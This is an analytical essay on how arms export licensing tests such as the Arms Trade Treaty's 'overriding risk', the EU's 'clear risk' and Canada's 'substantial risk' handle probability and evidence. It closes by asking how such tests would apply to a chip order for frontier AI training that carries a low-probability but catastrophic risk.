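# Clear-Risk and Overriding-Risk Export Tests and Low-Probability Catastrophic Harm

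## Export licensing and the question of catastrophic harm

An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods out of the country. A firm that wants to sell missiles or armoured vehicles to a foreign buyer applies to its national licensing authority and may not ship until the authority agrees. Under the Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025), a handbook for licensing officials, export licences also include those for brokers who arrange a sale between two other countries, for goods in transit, and for software or technology sent electronically or by telephone.

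Licensing practice differs from country to country. The *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024), by the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, gives a fair picture because it draws on governments' own accounts. Officials in the ministry of defence, foreign affairs or trade usually make the assessment. They look at the goods, the buyer and the likely use, consult embassies and intelligence services, and write a memorandum. Politicians often make the decision, either through a cabinet minister or a committee of several ministries. Most states set no formal deadline, but decisions commonly take sixty to ninety days, and sensitive cases can take six months or more. In some countries nobody can challenge the outcome in court, because the law treats an arms sale as a political decision.

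Much of the licensing file consists of promises from the buyer. In an end-user certificate, the buyer identifies itself, describes the goods and states their intended use. The exporting state may also ask the buyer to promise, for example, that it will not resell the goods, will respect the laws of war, or will allow on-site inspection.

A state can always refuse an arms sale for its own reasons, such as fear that it will later face the weapons in battle. Since the 1990s governments have also accepted a duty to refuse sales because of what the buyer may do to other people. European governments agreed common criteria in 1991 and 1992, adopted a code of conduct in 1998 and replaced it with binding rules in 2008. A global treaty followed in 2013.

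### The order of decision in the Arms Trade Treaty

The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) covers eight categories of conventional weapon, from battle tanks and warships to small arms, together with their ammunition and some of their parts. It came into force in December 2014. By August 2026 it had 118 member states, including China, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) on that month's conference. Membership does not guarantee that a state applies the tests. Article 5 obliges every member to maintain a national control system, but *Effective implementation of the ATT* (2026), from the British diplomatic forum Wilton Park, reports that just over half of members lack one.

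Under the treaty, an official first applies Article 6, which prohibits some transfers outright. The state must refuse a transfer that would violate binding UN Security Council measures, especially arms embargoes, or its relevant obligations under other international agreements. Under Article 6(3), it must also refuse if it knows at the time of the decision that the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. Article 6 covers every kind of transfer, including transit and brokering, while Article 7 covers only exports.

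Benefits do not count under Article 6. In the view of the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, a state that finds one of the prohibitions applicable must halt the export, regardless of the value of an alliance or any package of safeguards. This rule is harder to apply in practice because the state has to reach the finding first. Control Arms' *Indicator checklist for compliance with ATT Arts 6 & 7* (2026), a single page from a coalition of campaigning organisations, has officials consider any available safeguards before they rate the likelihood of atrocities as low, medium or high. On that approach, a safeguard can affect whether the state "knows" that the arms would serve a crime, but it cannot justify the export once the state does know.

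If Article 6 does not prohibit a sale, Article 7 requires the state to weigh the potential good and bad effects of the arms. The state first considers whether the arms would contribute to or undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) or human rights law. A serious violation is a grave breach, such as a war crime or torture. The state must also consider offences under the terrorism and organised-crime treaties it has joined, and the risk of serious gender-based violence and serious violence against women and children.

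The state next considers mitigating measures, which are steps that lower the risk of an export. If it still finds an "overriding risk" of any of the negative consequences, Article 7(3) prohibits it from authorising the export. Governments interpret "overriding" differently.

In a hypothetical case, a government fighting smugglers asks for two hundred armoured vehicles for its border guard. No embargo applies, and nothing suggests that the government plans atrocities, so Article 6 does not prohibit the sale. The vehicles might well make the border safer. But the country's riot police have a record of firing on crowds, and the vehicles could end up with them. The exporting state might demand a written undertaking that only the border guard will drive the vehicles, a right of inspection, and delivery in batches, so that it can stop if the undertaking is broken. It must then judge the remaining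 risk under Article 7(3).

*Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Beijer 2021), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that a state makes its licensing decision at one moment, while mitigation measures may need years to show results. A delivery certificate proves that the arms reached the intended recipient, but it gives no lasting assurance that they will stay there. If worrying information emerges after the state grants the licence, Article 7(7) only encourages it to reassess, and the vehicles may already be abroad.

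All this wording is deliberately loose. On Beijer's account of the negotiations, importing states did not want a treaty body questioning their choice of equipment. Exporting states wanted to keep the interpretation of the text, and the political responsibility for it, at the national level. Some of them treated arms sales as a tool of foreign policy and wanted to be free to give foreign policy more weight than any other consideration. So no international authority above the licensing official decides how much risk is too much in a particular case.

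### The EU's eight criteria

Under the European Union's older rules, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008), member states judge each application against eight criteria. The current wording of the criteria comes from the Council's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025). They cover the following: the exporter's international obligations; human rights and humanitarian law in the country of destination; conflict inside that country; regional peace; the security of member states and their allies; the buyer's conduct towards other countries; the risk that the goods will be diverted; and whether the purchase would seriously hamper the buyer's development. The first four can each compel a refusal, and the phrase "clear risk" appears in the criteria on human rights and regional peace. States are obliged only to take the other four into account.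 The rules are meant to set a common minimum, so members may be stricter. Each member keeps the final decision, but commercial interests may not affect how it applies the criteria.

### Probability, severity and strength of evidence

These texts use the word "risk" for three quantities that an insurer would keep separate: the probability of the harm, its severity, and the strength of the evidence for estimating either. The strength of the evidence is the easiest of the three to overlook.

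Two licensing officials might both put the chance of misuse at one in ten, the first based on records of forty earlier deliveries to the same brigade, four of which ended in abuse, and the second based on a newspaper article and a hunch. A single new cable from the embassy could move the second official's estimate to one in two or one in a hundred, but it would barely change the first official's.

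The legal wording refers to severity, probability and evidence without separating them. "Serious", in "serious violation", sets a minimum severity. "Could", "might" and "would" concern probability. An explanatory note in Control Arms' *Arms Trade Treaty Articles 6 & 7 Flowchart and Indicator Checklist* ranks the "would" of Article 6(3) as a lower standard than "will" and a higher one than "could". "Knowledge" seems to concern evidence. The International Committee of the Red Cross interprets it to include whatever a state can normally be expected to know from the information it has or can reasonably get. But Control Arms proposes reading "knowledge" and "would" together, so that a sufficiently high likelihood counts as knowledge, which merges the question of evidence with that of probability.

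Control Arms, a campaign group, has proposed a non-binding scheme that assesses probability and severity separately. Officials would first rate the likelihood of harm, based on the intent and capability of the people who might cause it. Under Article 7, they would then combine that likelihood with the impact if the harm occurred to reach an overall risk of low, medium or high. Article 6(3) would not require this second step, because the impact of genocide or war crimes is always high. The scheme allows a lower likelihood to justify refusal where the impact is serious enough.

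The scheme doesn't measure the strength of the evidence, so an official with extensive evidence and an official with only a rumour can tick the same box. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation leaves each state to judge, in good faith, how reliable its sources are and how much weight they deserve. Control Arms goes further and asks what standard of proof would suit a preventive rule. Proof beyond reasonable doubt belongs in a criminal court, which works after the fact and may take years. A state that waited for such proof would almost never refuse a sale until the crimes had begun. The note rejects the civil standard, the balance of probabilities, on the same grounds, and prefers something nearer to the reasonable suspicion that justifies opening a criminal investigation. That seems right for a rule meant to prevent harm, although the limits Control Arms sets, "more than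 mere suspicion" and "not near certainty", are very far apart.

Arms officials can mostly tolerate this confusion because the three quantities tend to rise and fall together in their work. They rely largely on evidence of past conduct. Under the EU's human rights criterion, for example, they look for signs that the same end-user has already used similar equipment against its own population. A bad record raises the probability of abuse, makes the estimate firmer, and shows what kind of abuse to expect.

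### An order for 100,000 chips

Now suppose a supplier receives an order for 100,000 advanced chips from a private company with no history of abuse. The company truthfully states that it will use them for a single run of frontier AI training, the large-scale computation that produces the most capable AI models. Some experts think the resulting system could cause civilization-scale harm, meaning harm that would kill a large part of humanity or permanently end its ability to govern its future. Others think the chance of this is negligible.

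The severity of catastrophic harm from AI could hardly be greater, but its probability is disputed. No AI system has ever caused such harm, so there is no record of past cases that could settle the dispute. An end-user certificate could be entirely accurate and still not help the licensing official judge the risk. There might not even be a perpetrator in the usual sense, if the harm came from a system whose makers did not intend it.

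None of the rules above governs this order directly. The Arms Trade Treaty binds only the states that have joined it. The United States signed it but told the UN in July 2019 that it does not intend to become a party. Computer chips are not among the treaty's eight categories, and the treaty covers components only in a form that provides the capability to assemble one of the listed weapons. The EU rules are slightly broader. Under Article 6 of the Common Position, as the Council of the European Union reworded it in 2025, the eight criteria also apply to listed dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, but only where there are serious grounds for believing that the end-user will be the armed forces, the internal security forces or a similar body, which a commercial AI developer is not.

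The rules place no direct duty on companies either. Even for arms manufacturers, the August 2026 conference was still asking for work on "possible voluntary guidance" to link their own human rights checks with the treaty, according to the ATT Secretariat.

Applying "clear risk" or "overriding risk" to the chip order is therefore arguing by analogy, whether a licensing state or a company choosing its customers makes the decision. The analogy has some merit because, in both cases, a party that would not itself do the harm controls something needed to do it, has to decide beforehand, and may be unable to get the goods back. The analogy is weakest where the arms tests rely on a suspect with a record, because the chip order involves no such suspect.

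The supplier needs a refusal threshold, meaning the probability of harm at or above which it must refuse. Neither the treaty nor the Common Position contains a number, and Control Arms adds that the required likelihood "is not a mathematical formula". An official can manage without a number when the order is for rifles and the buyer is a police force with a known past, but the gap is harder to ignore with the chip order. Almost nobody would defend the sale if the chance of civilization-scale harm were one in two, and almost nobody would block it at one in a trillion, because the same reasoning would stop a great deal of ordinary trade. The disagreement lies between those two probabilities. Governments wrote the test with torture and war crimes in mind, and it does not settle whether the threshold should stay where it is for those harms or be much lower when the possible victims are most of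 humanity.

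## What "clear risk" requires

Under Criterion Two of the EU Common Position, a member state first assesses the buyer country's attitude towards human rights and international humanitarian law. It must then "deny an export licence if there is a clear risk" that the equipment "might be used to commit or facilitate" internal repression, serious gender-based violence, serious violence against women or children, or other serious violations of human rights. The same test applies to serious violations of international humanitarian law. Internal repression includes torture, summary executions, disappearances and arbitrary detention. Member states must exercise "special caution and vigilance" towards countries where UN, EU or Council of Europe bodies have established serious human rights violations, but they may still license exports to them.

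The United Kingdom kept the formula after it left the EU. Under Criterion 2(c) of its December 2021 Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, the government refuses a licence if it finds a clear risk that someone might use the goods to commit a serious violation of humanitarian law, or to make one easier. When it set out the criteria to Parliament, the government said it would not refuse a licence over "a purely theoretical risk". It also told a parliamentary committee that its decisions were "evidence-based, not theoretical", and that it was applying the same test as before.

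The formula expresses uncertainty twice, in "risk" and again in "might". In its guidance to licensing officials, the Council of the European Union points out that this combination "requires a lower burden of evidence" than a clear risk that the buyer *will* use the equipment for repression. In the case of the armoured vehicles for the border guard, an official who had to show a clear risk that the riot police will turn them on a crowd would need grounds for predicting it, such as a leaked plan or an almost invariable habit. Under the "might" wording, the official only has to show that this is a real possibility, which can be done here because the riot police have fired on crowds before, the same commanders are in charge, and the vehicles suit the purpose.

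People who restate the test tend to replace "might" with "will", which restores the heavier burden that the drafters had removed. In *Update on export permits to Saudi Arabia* (2019), the Canadian deputy ministers Hannaford and Morgan told their minister that Britain would refuse a sale on a clear risk that the items "will be used to commit human rights violations". Even the Council's own paragraph on humanitarian law has officials assess the risk that the equipment "will be used" for violations.

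### What officials look at

Officials begin with the past and present record of the end-user and its country. They consider the government's policies, the effects of any campaign against terrorism, police training, and whether abuses go unpunished. They check which human rights treaties the country has ratified and what it has done to implement them, and whether the UN, EU ambassadors, campaigning organisations or the press have raised concerns. Officials give a lot of weight to a finding by a UN or European body, but they can conclude that serious violations have occurred without one. The violations do not have to be widespread or systematic.

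The Council also wants officials to assess realistically whether the goods could be used for repression. Armoured personnel carriers, body armour and surveillance equipment have all been used this way. For sales to security forces, officials must find out exactly which branch will receive the goods, because the army takes part in repression in some countries but not in others.

A country's past record can overstate or understate the current risk. The Council tells officials to give particular weight to the current situation, so a new government, or an existing one that has let in independent monitors, may receive a more favourable assessment. But a long period without well-publicised repression "is not on its own a reliable measure" of safety.

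Officials must also consider trends and future events that could reasonably be expected to set off repression, such as the Council's example of a forthcoming election. Suppose a police force fired on crowds at each of the last two elections, has behaved well for the three years since, and faces another election scheduled for the spring. An official who refused the export now would be forecasting repression that has not happened yet, based on two earlier cases of the same kind.

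To assess compliance with the law of armed conflict, officials look at the recipient's record, its formal commitments, and its capacity to use the equipment lawfully and keep possession of it. The Council considers that isolated violations may not justify refusal, but that a pattern of violations, or a failure to punish them, should cause serious concern. Officials could therefore approve exports to an army that prosecutes all ten of its crimes but refuse them to one that prosecutes none of its five.

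### Whether "clear" describes the probability or the evidence

"Clear risk" could mean that the probability of harm is large or that the evidence of risk is strong. Officials rarely have to choose between these readings, because a recipient with a bad record usually meets both.

Two hypothetical cases show how the readings differ. In the first, a state has records of 200 comparable deliveries to a well-studied army. Ten led to serious violations, so the official puts the risk that the next delivery will do so at 5%, and more research would hardly change that estimate. In the second, the buyer is an interior ministry set up last month. A single defector claims that the ministry wants the weapons for a massacre, and nobody can verify the claim. The official thinks there is a 60% chance that the defector is telling the truth, and sees almost no danger otherwise.

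If a "clear" risk means a large one, with a probability above one half, the state must refuse the ministry and may supply the army. If the threshold is 3%, it must refuse both. No probability threshold would require it to refuse the army while allowing it to supply the ministry.

The evidence reading does that, and it can be written as a rule with two numbers. The state must refuse if the official is at least *c* confident that the probability of misuse is at least *f*. The floor, *f*, is low because the goods only "might" be misused, and the required confidence, *c*, is high because the risk must be "clear". If *f* is 2% and *c* is 90%, the state must refuse the sale to the army, because after ten violations in 200 deliveries the official can be more than 99% confident that the army's true rate is above 2%. The sale to the ministry can go ahead, because the official is only 60% confident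 that there is any real danger.

The evidence reading fits the texts better. The Council says "might" lowers the burden of evidence, and the British government contrasts "evidence-based" with "theoretical", which concerns how well a risk is supported rather than how large it is. But this reading still needs a floor on probability. Without one, a perfectly documented one-in-a-million risk would count as clear, and the test would block rifle sales to almost every army.

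Its result for the ministry is still hard to accept. An official who believes that a sale will more likely than not end in a massacre should not approve it just because the witness is unreliable. A rule like that would also reward buyers for keeping inspectors and journalists out. In most cases, the official has little time to find out more. According to the *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024*, the UK government's licensing unit processed 15,464 standard individual licences that year and completed 60% of them within twenty working days. If the official cannot learn more before the decision is due, they have to give some weight to the probability alone.

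So "clear" is probably best read as requiring good evidence of a fairly modest probability, while allowing refusal on weaker evidence when the estimated probability is high. On that reading, the 5% army fails the test. In practice states seem to be more lenient, and the Council's remark about isolated incidents lets them do this without saying what rate of abuse they will tolerate.

### Tests with a number

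Canada is one of the few exporters to have roughly quantified its test. Its Export and Import Permits Act requires the foreign minister to refuse a permit for military goods if, after considering mitigating measures, the minister finds a "substantial risk" of serious violations or certain other harms. The Act does not define the term, so the foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, had to define it for a contract worth 14.8 billion Canadian dollars to supply Saudi Arabia with armoured vehicles.

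Canada stopped approving new permits for Saudi Arabia in November 2018, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. In a memo ten months later, Hannaford and Morgan called the kingdom's human rights record "problematic" but reported no credible evidence linking Canadian exports to any violation. Officials had 48 more applications ready for approval. Hannaford and Morgan also noted that companies and campaigners wanted to know what level of risk would lead to a refusal.

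In April 2020, according to Amnesty International Canada and Project Ploughshares' *No Credible Evidence* (2021), the ministry defined a substantial risk as a "direct, present and foreseeable" one and required misuse to be "more likely than not". It found a substantial risk of violations for air-to-surface missiles and for aircraft used in airstrikes, but not for the armoured vehicles that Canada was selling. For the vehicles, it relied on the lack of credible evidence of misuse and on 25 years of exports. It accepted that photographs of captured and destroyed Saudi vehicles probably showed some made in Canada, but attributed these to "battlefield losses". Canada then resumed issuing new permits.

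Seven Canadian organisations objected in an open letter published by the disarmament research group Project Ploughshares (2020) that the ministry had made a pattern of repeated behaviour a "key element" of the test, and had then searched for repeated misuse instead of risk. They did not object to "more likely than not", but argued that an approach that "waits for violations to take place" defeats the purpose of a treaty meant to prevent them.

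The ministry could fairly defend using past conduct as the best predictor it has, since officials who ignored it would be guessing. That argument gives less support to the ministry's decision to ask mainly about conduct involving Canadian goods. Many UN reports covered the Saudi-led coalition's general conduct in Yemen, but the conduct of Saudi units in Canadian vehicles was much harder to observe. By narrowing the question, the ministry left itself little evidence, and it then treated that lack of evidence as reassuring. Under Criterion Two, which is wider, officials consider "this or similar technology" and the country's record as a whole.

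"More likely than not" is also a very high bar for a preventive rule. Suppose one in three shipments to an army leads to a war crime. Each shipment would pass the test, but after ten shipments, if the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one has led to a war crime is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. Control Arms had good reason to reject the balance of probabilities as a standard of proof for arms exports.

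Global Affairs Canada softened its definition of substantial risk in 2021, when it dropped the word "present" in its *Inquiry of Ministry*, a reply to questions from a parliamentary committee. The risk must rest on more than "mere possibility, theory or suspicion", and "in most cases" it becomes substantial when misuse is more likely than not, though misuse need not be highly likely. The ministry also conceded the critics' main point, at least on paper, by accepting that a lack of evidence of earlier misuse does not show that there is no substantial risk.

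The softer definition did not produce a stricter result in Global Affairs Canada's *Review of export permits to Türkiye*. The ministry found credible evidence that drones carrying Canadian sensors were used in Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan was at war with Armenian forces. Türkiye appeared to have passed on the drones months after promising not to transfer the sensors. The ministry also concluded that Canadian exports *could* be used to break the ban on the use of force between states. It still found no substantial risk under any of its criteria. In April 2021 the minister nevertheless cancelled 29 permits under a general power that does not depend on the risk test.

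Global Affairs Canada's *Annual Report on Strategic Goods and Technologies* for 2025 defines substantial risk as "direct and foreseeable" and omits the phrase "more likely than not". Saudi Arabia was again Canada's largest customer for military goods outside the United States, at about 404 million dollars.

The United States adopted the same threshold and then dropped it. President Biden's arms transfer policy of February 2023 prohibited a transfer if officials judged it "more likely than not" that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or other serious violations. President Trump rescinded that policy on 14 March 2025 and reinstated his own 2018 policy on 9 April. *U.S. Reinstitutes 2018 Arms Trade Policy* (Liang, 2025) reports that the 2018 policy prohibits a transfer only if an official has "actual knowledge" of a likely misuse. An executive order of February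 2026 puts the 2018 policy into effect. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, believes the order shifts the emphasis of arms sales from strategy to commerce.

It is unclear whether the 50% threshold changed many decisions while it was in force. Shetty (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden's Arms Transfers Policy*, calls its effect disputed and describes a report that the Biden administration made to Congress in May 2024 under a companion memorandum. The administration said that Israel might have violated humanitarian law in Gaza, and gave the lack of verifiable evidence as its reason for continuing to supply arms. A government that adopts a 50% threshold may never reach it if it declines to estimate the risk until the evidence is good.

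### What the courts have reviewed

Judges have mostly examined how governments estimate risk and have left the estimate itself to them. The leading English judgment is the Court of Appeal's *Campaign Against Arms Trade v Secretary of State for International Trade* (2019). The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group, had challenged licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen. The group argued that the estimate of future risk depended above all on whether the Saudi-led coalition had a pattern of past violations. The government had never tried to settle that question. *UK decision to licence arms exports to Saudi Arabia unlawful*, by the law firm Deighton Pierce Glynn, quotes passages in which the judges noted that the government did not seek to assess the likelihood of a breach "in any specific case" and had never made an overall assessment either.

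The court held that this was unlawful. The judges wrote, in a line quoted by the law firm Leigh Day, that the question of a historic pattern was one "which required to be faced". The government had to make at least some assessment of whether past incidents were violations and, if they were, whether later reforms had removed the clear risk. The judges did not themselves find a clear risk, and they sent the licences back for a new decision. In July 2020 the government announced that it had completed the assessment, that the possible violations were isolated incidents that formed no pattern, and that licensing would resume.

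The judgment makes it harder for a government to excuse its ignorance of the record, which helps when a buyer keeps observers out. It also ties the test more closely to past incidents, so a minister who studies all of them, finds no pattern and grants the licence is now in a strong position in court.

Dutch judges went further for a time. The Netherlands hosts a regional warehouse for American-owned F-35 fighter jet parts, and a 2016 licence with no end date allowed deliveries from it to Israel. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued in late 2023 and lost in the district court that December. But in February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague applied the test itself, found a clear risk of serious violations in Gaza, and ordered the state to stop deliveries within seven days.

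The Supreme Court overturned that order on 3 October 2025. WorldECR's *Dutch Supreme Court orders government to reassess ban on F-35 parts* (2025) reports that the court held that courts must show considerable restraint in matters of foreign policy and security, and that the decision belonged to the minister. But the court gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence. It held that a minister who reassesses a licence because circumstances have changed must check whether the Common Position or the Arms Trade Treaty now requires refusal. Within hours the foreign minister, David van Weel, announced that the ban would stay. The government called it "unreasonable" to resume exports "given the current circumstances", but did not commit itself to a view on how high the risk was.

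The two supervising courts have together made it unlawful not to assess whether there is a clear risk, but neither has told ministers what probability would be too high.

British policy on Israel shows how much a government can refuse under the test. In September 2024 it suspended about 30 of roughly 350 licences for goods that the Israeli military might use in Gaza. By September 2026 it had also refused more than 50 new applications, bringing the total to over 80 (Prinsley, 2026, *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel*). Parts that go into the shared international supply for the F-35 are largely exempt. Since 8 September 2026 ministers have also had to consider the unlawfulness of Israel's occupation, a requirement that one of them described as a "double lock". The UN, journalists and campaigning groups had documented years of fighting before these refusals, so officials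 did not need to rely on theoretical forecasts.

### Harms without a record

A buyer's first offence is always difficult to foresee. If the end-user has no history, officials can still look at similar forces elsewhere, or at what other buyers have done with the same equipment. If no such record exists either, the Council tells them to ask "what is the possibility" of future misuse, but gives no indicators for answering the question.

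Civilization-scale harm falls entirely under that last question. It can happen only once, so there are no past cases to consult. Many of its possible causes also have no agreed model to use in place of past cases. A harm is speculative when it has neither a record nor an agreed model.

A clean record is good evidence of safety only if the harm had a real chance to occur. Suppose one official fears that a brigade abuses one delivery in three, and another believes that it never does. Ten clean deliveries are strong evidence against the first view, because if it were right, there would be less than a 2% chance of such a run. Now suppose two experts disagree about the next generation of AI systems. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the other at one in a million, and both think that all earlier systems were too weak to cause one. Both views therefore make a past without catastrophe almost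 certain, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, the record does not change the odds between them. Another decade of harmless weaker systems would not change the odds either.

The tests treat low-probability catastrophic harm differently, mostly by accident. If a pattern of repeated behaviour is a key element, as it was in Canada's 2020 review, a supplier could never have to refuse because of a harm that can't be repeated. A test of "actual knowledge" would almost never require refusal either. The British exclusion of "purely theoretical" risks leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe inside the test if the phrase means negligible, but removes the whole category, however probable the harm, if it means supported by theory alone. If "clear" refers to the size of the risk, the test can in principle cover a speculative harm, but someone must first estimate the probability, and the experts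 who might do so disagree.

Some of the Council's questions would still be useful, because they concern the recipient's capacity and good faith and do not depend on an earlier disaster. Officials ask whether an army trains its soldiers in the law, guards its stockpiles, investigates its own failures and lets outsiders check. They could ask an AI developer whether it tests its models for dangerous behaviour, keeps its published safety commitments and admits independent inspectors. The answers would help to distinguish careful buyers from reckless ones. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from them would be harder, because nobody has been able to observe how often careful or reckless developers cause one.

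## What "overriding risk" requires

Under a clear-risk test, an official who finds a clear risk of war crimes must refuse the licence, even if the same weapons would help the buyer to repel an invasion. Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires refusal when the risk is "overriding", and governments have disagreed about what that word means since the negotiations. On the fixed-threshold reading, a state must refuse once the risk reaches a set level, whatever the export's benefits, while on the balancing reading it must refuse only if the risk outweighs those benefits.

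### How the word entered the treaty

*Export and Export Assessment* (Casey-Maslen, Clapham and colleagues, 2016), a chapter of the Oxford commentary on the treaty, traces the wording through successive drafts. At the preparatory talks of July 2010, delegates proposed refusing exports that carried a "substantial" or a "clear" risk, and noted that the right level of risk would depend on the kind of harm. The chair's draft of July 2011 used "substantial risk", and all eight of its criteria described harms. The final text applies one standard to every harm.

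The word "overriding" first appeared on 3 July 2012, in an "overriding presumption against authorization" that applied if a state found a substantial risk that the buyer would use the arms for serious violations. The state could still approve the export in an exceptional case if it took precautions. By 26 July, the draft instead prohibited exports that carried an "overriding risk". Under the earlier wording, a substantial risk created a presumption that outweighed most arguments for exporting, whereas under the later wording the risk itself may have to outweigh those arguments.

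Several states tried to bring back "substantial" or a similar word. At least one influential state, which Casey-Maslen and colleagues do not name, wanted to remain free to arm governments under pressure, and in some cases armed groups, despite the risk of misuse. Attempts to remove "overriding" continued until the final conference in March 2013 but failed.

The conference president made one other change that matters for balancing. In the 2012 draft, the state had to ask whether the *export* would contribute to peace and security, while in the revised text it had to ask whether the arms themselves would. Casey-Maslen and colleagues conclude that the particular weapons on order must make a definite contribution, so a buyer's general need for weapons is not enough. A small consignment would be hard to justify on that basis.

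### The rival readings

When New Zealand ratified the treaty in September 2014, it declared that it would treat an overriding risk as a "substantial" one, using the word that had been rejected. Liechtenstein and Switzerland, which ratified over the following months, declared that a state must refuse if any of the listed harms is more likely than not, even after allowing for mitigating measures. Both said that "overriding risk" *encompasses* this duty. Read literally, that wording leaves open whether a state might also have to refuse at a lower probability.

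The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation later sent governments a questionnaire asking how they interpreted the term. Twenty member states and the European Union replied. The group lists their answers: a "substantial risk", a "clear risk", a "high" potential for harm, and a harm that is "very likely" or "more likely than not". Some states said that a risk is overriding if they cannot mitigate it sufficiently, or at all. None of the listed answers mentions weighing the risk against a benefit.

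The states that answered "clear risk" were mostly EU members, which said that the two terms broadly match. But Karczmarz (2026), chair of the EU's working group on arms exports, has since described "clear risk" as broader than "overriding risk" and "possibly requiring less evidence", in *Risk Assessment in the EU*, a presentation to a treaty meeting in Geneva on 16 March. If that is right, an EU state will sometimes have to refuse an export that the treaty would allow. Karczmarz also said that an export that strengthens national security starts with a favourable assessment, but that this does not prejudice the separate analysis of human rights, humanitarian law and regional security.

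In 2015, Amnesty International interpreted "overriding risk" as a balancing test. As Casey-Maslen and colleagues quote it, the exporting state must first demonstrate that the export would make a positive contribution to peace and security, and then show that the possible harms are not "so grave and likely as to override" that contribution. This reading lets benefits count but puts the burden of proof on the exporter. A shipment with no demonstrable value for peace would fail the first step even if the risk were small, whereas a fixed risk threshold would let it through.

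The text favours balancing, since in ordinary English an overriding consideration is one that matters more than the others. Casey-Maslen and colleagues add that if only the level of harm mattered, the drafters would have had no reason to mention a contribution to peace and security. Supporters of a fixed threshold reply that it would be easier to apply consistently. The commentary accepts this but calls it "more of a policy than a legal argument". The French and Spanish texts, *prépondérant* and *preponderante*, give the Swiss reading a little more support. A preponderant risk could be one that outweighs other considerations, but it could also be one that is more likely than not, as in the "preponderance of the evidence" that American civil courts require.

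State practice might still settle the matter the other way. Under the general law of treaties, later practice counts towards interpretation if it establishes that the parties agree on what the treaty means. Casey-Maslen and colleagues think a fixed threshold could in time become the authoritative reading if enough states insist on it. A few declarations and a questionnaire that most members did not answer fall well short of such agreement, and the United Kingdom has since argued in court for balancing.

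### What mitigation changes

Under Article 7(2), the official first considers mitigating measures, then judges the risk that would remain with them in place. That risk can be much smaller than the risk in the original application.

Suppose the official considering the armoured vehicles for the border guard puts the chance that riot police will use them against a crowd at 55%, and expects inspections and delivery in batches to lower it to 40%. On the Swiss reading, the state must refuse the export without those measures but may permit it with them. If the measures had instead lowered the chance from 95% to 55%, they would have prevented far more harm, but the state would still have had to refuse. On the balancing reading, every reduction in risk counts, but so do the drawbacks of the measures. For example, if delivery in batches leaves the border exposed for another year, the vehicles do less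 good.

A government that wants to make the sale has a reason to be optimistic about mitigation, but little evidence supports that optimism. Casey-Maslen and colleagues distinguish routine checks, such as end-user certificates, from projects aimed at a specific risk, such as securing the buyer's weapons stores or training its soldiers in the laws of war. They advise caution in counting the projects' benefits, which may come too late. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation cites research by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which found that states rarely use measures aimed directly at the risks in Article 7 because they lack the resources. Where states do offer training, its effects may not last.

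Some governments told the working group that they mitigate risk through their own procedures, such as consulting embassies and intelligence services or requiring every relevant authority to consent. These steps may improve the risk estimate or stop a bad sale, but they don't change how the buyer behaves once it has the weapons.

The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty* (2019) defines an overriding risk as one that measures cannot substantially reduce or eliminate. Taken alone, this definition gives strange results. A 1% risk that no measure could reduce would count as overriding, but a risk cut from 40% to 20% would not, even though one shipment in five would still end in a violation. The clinic also says, however, that once a state has found a clear or substantial risk of a serious human rights violation, it is hard to imagine measures that would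 effectively mitigate it, so in practice its reading is close to New Zealand's.

### Arming people against genocide

The best argument for balancing is that people sometimes need weapons to survive. Suppose a militia is destroying a minority's villages one after another, and the minority's defence force asks for rifles. The force is badly trained, and some of its members have shot prisoners. The supplier thinks it more likely than not that someone will shoot a prisoner with one of the new rifles. If the threshold is one half, the supplier must refuse, and the militia will probably take the next village. Casey-Maslen and colleagues give examples of benefits that may outweigh possible misuse, including defence against genocide or crimes against humanity and defence of a people's right to self-determination against an oppressive state.

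Andrew Clapham, who co-wrote the commentary, had objected to this reasoning in a 2013 article. He wrote that it "comes very close to consequentialist reasoning", in which the end justifies the means, and that this "flies in the face of the theory and practice of human rights". Human rights are supposed to protect a person from being sacrificed for the benefit of others. International law forbids a government to torture one prisoner even if that would save a hundred people, and a prisoner's right not to be shot is no weaker when his captors are defending a village.

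Clapham's objection is strongest when the supplier is nearly certain that the crime will happen. If the supplier *knows* that the rifles would be used for war crimes, Article 6(3) already forbids the transfer, however many villagers it might save. When the supplier is less certain, even someone who rejects balancing has to decide how much risk is too much, because almost any army might commit a violation with the weapons it buys. Refusing the rifles also harms the villagers they would have protected, although the supplier does not attack them itself.

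Clapham's warning does apply to much weaker cases than genocide. A government can describe almost any sale to a friendly state as a contribution to stability. The people who may be shot or bombed with the weapons usually do not gain from that stability, and they have no say in the decision.

### Two sales that divide the readings

Suppose a government asks for patrol vehicles to protect several towns from insurgents. The supplier expects the vehicles to save 500 lives, but there is a 60% chance that the government's soldiers will use them to commit one unlawful killing. Another government asks for long-range missiles. These would save about 100 lives by deterring some border raids, but there is a 0.1% chance that the government will fire them at a neighbour's cities and kill a million people.

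A fixed threshold of one half prohibits the sale of the patrol vehicles and permits the sale of the missiles. Balancing does the reverse, at least if the supplier weighs lives lost against lives saved. The vehicles would cause 0.6 deaths on average and save 500 lives. The missiles would cause 1,000 deaths on average (0.1% of a million) and save 100 lives.

Lowering the threshold does not make the two readings agree. The threshold would have to be 0.1% or lower to prohibit the missiles. Because it is fixed regardless of the number of deaths, it would then also prohibit the patrol vehicles and, very probably, most of the world's arms trade.

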